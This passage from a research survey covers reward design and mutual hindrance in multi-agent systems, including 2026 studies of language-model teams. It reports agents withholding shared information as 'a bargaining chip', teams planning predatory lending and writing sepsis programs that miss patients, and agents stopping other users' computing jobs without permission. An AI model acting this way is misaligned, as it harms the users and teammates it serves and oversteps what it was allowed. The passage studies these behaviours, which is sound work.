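A fixed tolerance takes no account of how much a harmful action achieves, so it can fail to reward actions that do more good than harm. The second robot at A causes the first one a loss of 1 but raises G by 1.1, and a tolerance of 0.5 wrongly keeps it out. If a robot makes a delivery worth 10 but causes losses of 3 by delaying others, its D is 7. With a cap of 2, a penalty of 2 and a tolerance of 1.5, its satisficing reward is 0, the same as for doing nothing.

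An action that harms one agent may also benefit another. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that an agent should not aim to avoid side effects that everyone likes, and it adds the effect on other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own reward. Suppose a robot delays two others by one step each while clearing a path that saves a third robot five steps. The net effect is a gain of three steps, so the robot should receive no penalty. A rule that checks each delayed robot separately, with a tolerance of less than one step, would penalise it twice. The satisficing reward uses the net harm hᵢ, so it correctly gives no penalty here.

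*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* ranks the agents' tasks strictly above avoiding side effects. Under this ranking, a robot with two equally good routes takes the less harmful one, but it never takes a longer route to spare the others. The robot still makes the delivery, but it would also make a delivery worth 1 that caused delays worth 100.

### Evading the penalty

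A fixed threshold encourages agents to keep the harm they cause just below it. With a tolerance of 1.5, an agent that does 1.4 units of harm to the others receives no penalty, and a hundred such agents can do 140 units of harm unpenalised. A penalty proportional to the harm, as in D, applies even when each agent's harm is small.

Agents can also escape a penalty by hindering others in ways it doesn't cover. *PRIMAL*'s penalty, as written, applies only to robots that stay on their goals. A robot could stand one square away and block the same corridor, losing 0.5 a step, which is less than the penalty of 2. In Tang and colleagues' method, an agent can penalise only those it can see, so a harmful action out of sight goes unpenalised.

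Agents can also exploit rewards for punishing others. Tang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that gives agents extra reward for punishing in line with the group's norms. In the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action to earn this reward, and they never learned to collect coins.

Tang and colleagues' own agents pay to punish, so they have no such incentive. To save money, they punish an opponent less often when past fines haven't reduced its harmful behaviour, as happened with opponents programmed always to defect. A learning agent that looked far enough ahead could therefore profit from ignoring the fines until the others stopped fining it.

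## Rewards and hindrance in teams of language models

Language models increasingly work in teams whose members send each other messages, run programs and divide up tasks. Training with rewards changes a model's behavior across many tasks, as it does for the learners described so far. A written instruction, called a prompt, steers the model in a single task without further training. Difference rewards and satisficing rewards work through training, so they can apply only to teams whose models are being trained. Many teams consist of ready-made models that only receive prompts, and these models can also hinder each other.

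### A shared reward for a swarm

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four identical agents, all copies of one small language model. The agents have no leader and no fixed roles. Each works on its own copy of the problem and can message the others whenever it likes. Every agent receives the same team reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × T ÷ A)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the team has generated, and A is the team's allowance.

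The reward counts only the team's best result. If one agent out of four is right, the sum of their rewards is 1, the average is 0.25, and the best result is 1. If all four are right, the sum is 4, while the average and the best result are both 1. Jha and colleagues rejected the sum because it gives a larger team a higher reward just for its size. They rejected the average because every agent would then gain from having its own correct answer, so the agents would tend to work alone and debate afterwards until they agreed.

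Like a satisficing reward, this reward stops rising at a set level, because a second correct answer adds nothing. It penalizes wasted text, but one agent's waste has little effect on the penalty. An agent that uses up its whole allowance lowers a successful team's reward by about 0.06 in a team of four and by less than 0.02 in a team of 16.

Eight teams attempt each problem, and the training signal compares each team's reward with the average of the eight. This reduces noise by removing the effect of differences in problem difficulty. An agent's signal still varies with what its teammates do, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that it gets noisier as the team grows.

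They used two tasks. In one, each agent has a private number, and the team must submit a sorted list of all the numbers. In the other, the agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms for an exit, which any of them could find alone. The table shows how often groups of four succeeded after training.

| Training | Private numbers | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 13% | 91% |
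| Team reward, without messages | – | 70% |
| Each agent trained alone | – | 80% |
| Imitating successful teams | 35% | – |

In the maze, the individual reward did as well as the team reward, because a teammate's report of a dead end helps an agent find the exit itself. Much of the teams' skill there came from demonstrations, which had brought them to 85% before they trained on any reward.

In the number task, sending a number helps only the other agents. Late in training with the individual reward, agents that never sent their number submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. A silent member lowered its team's success rate by about 6 percentage points. This is hindrance in the strict sense, but the agents don't seem to have planned it. Training had reinforced whatever behavior happened to earn reward. The silent agents mentioned rewards in only 1%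 of their reasoning steps, and in nearly half they still intended to send their number.

Without further training, teams of eight still solved the number task more than twenty times as often as teams that had learned by imitation, but every method did poorly with 16 agents. In the maze, the lead over agents trained alone was about 9 points with four agents and 7 with six. It disappeared in larger groups, where at least one agent nearly always finds the exit anyway. The experiments cover only two tasks and small models, with one training run per condition.

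*Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains every agent on a single team reward, in teams where a chief agent hires specialists. It defends this choice by noting that independent learners with only the team reward have matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution on a set of StarCraft tasks. Jha and colleagues note that a single agent that thinks for longer achieves about three fifths of *Avalon-M1*'s gain with the same number of tokens.

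### Marginal credit for messages

A difference reward is easy to miscalculate when the agents' main actions are messages. Suppose one agent reports a dead end in the maze, and a teammate avoids it and finds the exit. If the designer deletes the first agent from the record but keeps the teammate's moves, the team still finds the exit and has used fewer tokens, so the helpful agent's difference reward is slightly negative. To credit the message, the designer has to rerun the team without it and let the teammate choose its moves again.

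*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies difference rewards to pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems. A "Thinker" writes reasoning and a "Solver" turns it into an answer. The Thinker's credit is the grade for the joint answer minus the grade the Solver gets when it answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's credit is a mixture of the joint and solo results. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems.

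| Model | Untrained | Shared reward | Marginal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

Marginal credit beat the shared reward in all four cases, but by at most 2.2 points, and in three of them the shared reward had already produced most of the improvement. Across all the problem sets, marginal credit won 13 of 18 comparisons. With a different training algorithm, it won 7 of 15, lost 5 and tied 3. On a competition with 40 questions, marginal credit gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. It also used more computing, because the Solver has to answer each problem again on its own.

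Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to removing an agent altogether. A Solver that normally reads a plan is in an unusual situation when it gets none, so comparing runs with and without the Thinker measures the value of having a Thinker at all. More reruns don't correct this. The error is the same for every message the Thinker could have sent, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

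Their method, C3, replaces the message with others that the same agent might have written and reruns everything after it. Suppose four alternative plans lead to a correct answer in 100%, 50%, 25% and 25% of the reruns. The first plan's credit is 1 minus the average of the other three, or about 0.67. The second gets 0, and the last two get about −0.33 each. This credit is close to the aristocrat utility, but it uses a few sampled messages instead of every possible action.

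Over five training runs of a two-agent team, C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than MAGRPO, which gives cooperating agents a shared signal. With four reruns per message, C3's rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic of the kind COMA uses. These results are better evidence for marginal credit than the mixed results from removing the Thinker.

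Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments suggest that a less noisy signal should help less in small teams, which could explain the small gains from removing the Thinker. But C3's team also had only two agents, so the choice of comparison probably matters too.

C3 needs many reruns when the chain of agents is long. If a designer can run only eight reruns per problem and the team makes five decisions, each decision gets fewer than two reruns on average, which isn't enough to compare even two messages. The method also requires a record of everything the later agents react to. A live website that changes between runs, for example, would break the guarantee.

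### Withholding information that costs nothing to share

The agents that withheld their numbers had learned to do so from a reward. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether ready-made models withhold information when they gain nothing by it.

Ten copies of the same model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information spread across the agents. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. Agents can request and send as much as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. A completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the total revenue and to cooperate.

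A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task as soon as possible completes 204 tasks. The table gives each model's result as a percentage of that number. In one further test the system took over the requesting, and in another it took over the answering.

| Model | Tasks completed | Requests answered | Tasks with automatic requests | Tasks with automatic answers |
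|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 108% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 52% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 66% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 60% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 77% | 30% | 14% |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro's 108% includes information that nobody had requested.)

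OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the system answered requests on its behalf, so it understood the task, but its agents withheld information from each other. In 39% of their private notes, they planned to withhold something or to use it as leverage, and one note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini among the models that fail to cooperate, but this is less convincing. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, and only 0.1% of its notes showed any intention to withhold. It did much worse once the system began sending requests automatically, perhaps because it couldn't cope with so many.

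In this game, sending information doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so the local reward gives agents no reason to help. It still passes the share test for alignment, which penalises a reward only when it and G move in opposite directions. Capping each agent's revenue wouldn't help, because the agents aren't withholding information to earn more. A difference reward would at least favour sharing, since sending a piece of information that completes a task raises G.

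Yadav and colleagues tried something similar by promising agents $1,000 for each piece they shared. The number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100, less than half of what was possible. A three-step instruction (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low score but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

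None of this involved training, so the agents' habits must have come from earlier training or from how they interpreted the situation. Hindrance can thus appear in a task that doesn't reward it. All eight models date from 2025, so we don't know how common it is in newer ones.

### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can also harm a team's result by doing only their own part. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics every time. When a simulated bank asked for more profitable loans, a single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, but a team of the same models planned to look for customers in low-income areas. In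 some teams, agents ignored others that raised ethical concerns.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each, with $500 for everyone else, already costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

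A team of one project manager and eight programmers wrote programs that caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The teams' sepsis programs scored lower on safety but did save money. A designer who had tested only single agents would not have expected the lower safety score.

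Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team ran the complete program less often and so noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice a problem, they were less likely to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the sepsis gap. A language model identified the behaviours from transcripts, but it had been given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

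The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any file. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. In the sepsis task, neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

The theory of difference rewards may help explain why a single lead works better. If any of eight programmers could repair a fault, the team needs only one of them to do it. That gives eight equally good arrangements, much like the six best splits of the four robots. A reward that treats all the programmers alike doesn't single out any one of these arrangements, so naming a lead settles the choice.

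### Agents that work for different users

The programmers had a common goal, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the users share a limited resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome and lists what helped.

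| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team with messages | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for computing jobs | 64% | 30% | A lead that ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling agents the priority order |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Explicit booking instructions |
| Group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | – | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

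In the budget task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because it freed budget for more valuable work, though the users who lost their jobs would no doubt object. A penalty for every such action could therefore lower G, as setting the tolerance too low does for the four robots.

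In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or other advice when they should have moved a routine booking. Telling them not to, along with two other rules, raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%. The group orders failed because requests often went unread. Agents nearly always sent the relevant request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view at checkout only about half to two thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of the Opus 5 runs then succeeded. A plain rerun fixed 46%, and letting only a lead agent check out did hardly better than that.

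A new reward would be hard to apply in these settings, even in training. The agents belong to different users, so there may be no single designer who can decide what G is and train them all on it.

### Can written objectives replace numerical rewards?

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that designing rewards by hand for multi-agent systems is becoming obsolete. They think people should instead describe what they want in ordinary language, because a description keeps more of the intended meaning than a formula, a language model can revise it when agents misbehave, and people without technical training can check it. They regard difference rewards as a partial solution that scales poorly and needs privileged information.

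Su and colleagues distinguish two ways of using language. In the first, a language model turns the description into a numerical reward, and ordinary learners train on it. Their main evidence is EUREKA, in which rewards written by GPT-4 beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, but most of the evidence they cite comes from single agents. Urgun and Gungor's results give partial support for teams. The language model's rewards beat the hand-written ones in every task when it had diagnostics, but not always without them. In this approach a language model writes the reward, but the agents still learn from numbers, which can still be misaligned or noisy.

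In the second, the agents are themselves language models and coordinate by talking. The experiments favour specific instructions over general goals. Telling o3 to maximise total revenue and cooperate achieved little, while step-by-step rules worked well for GPT-5-mini and in the clinic. Specific written house rules against overriding other agents' choices improved the group orders, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator.

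Su and colleagues concede that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" is ambiguous. They propose five experiments to test their claims but have not run them. For the near future, they expect language to set the broad objective and numerical rewards to shape the details.

In their number task, Jha and colleagues gave every agent the same prompt. They asked the agents to share their numbers and told them that the whole team would receive the same reward, with no bonus for being right individually. But they trained some agents on an individual reward that contradicted this prompt, since it depended only on whether each agent's own list was correct. Many of these agents stopped sending their numbers.
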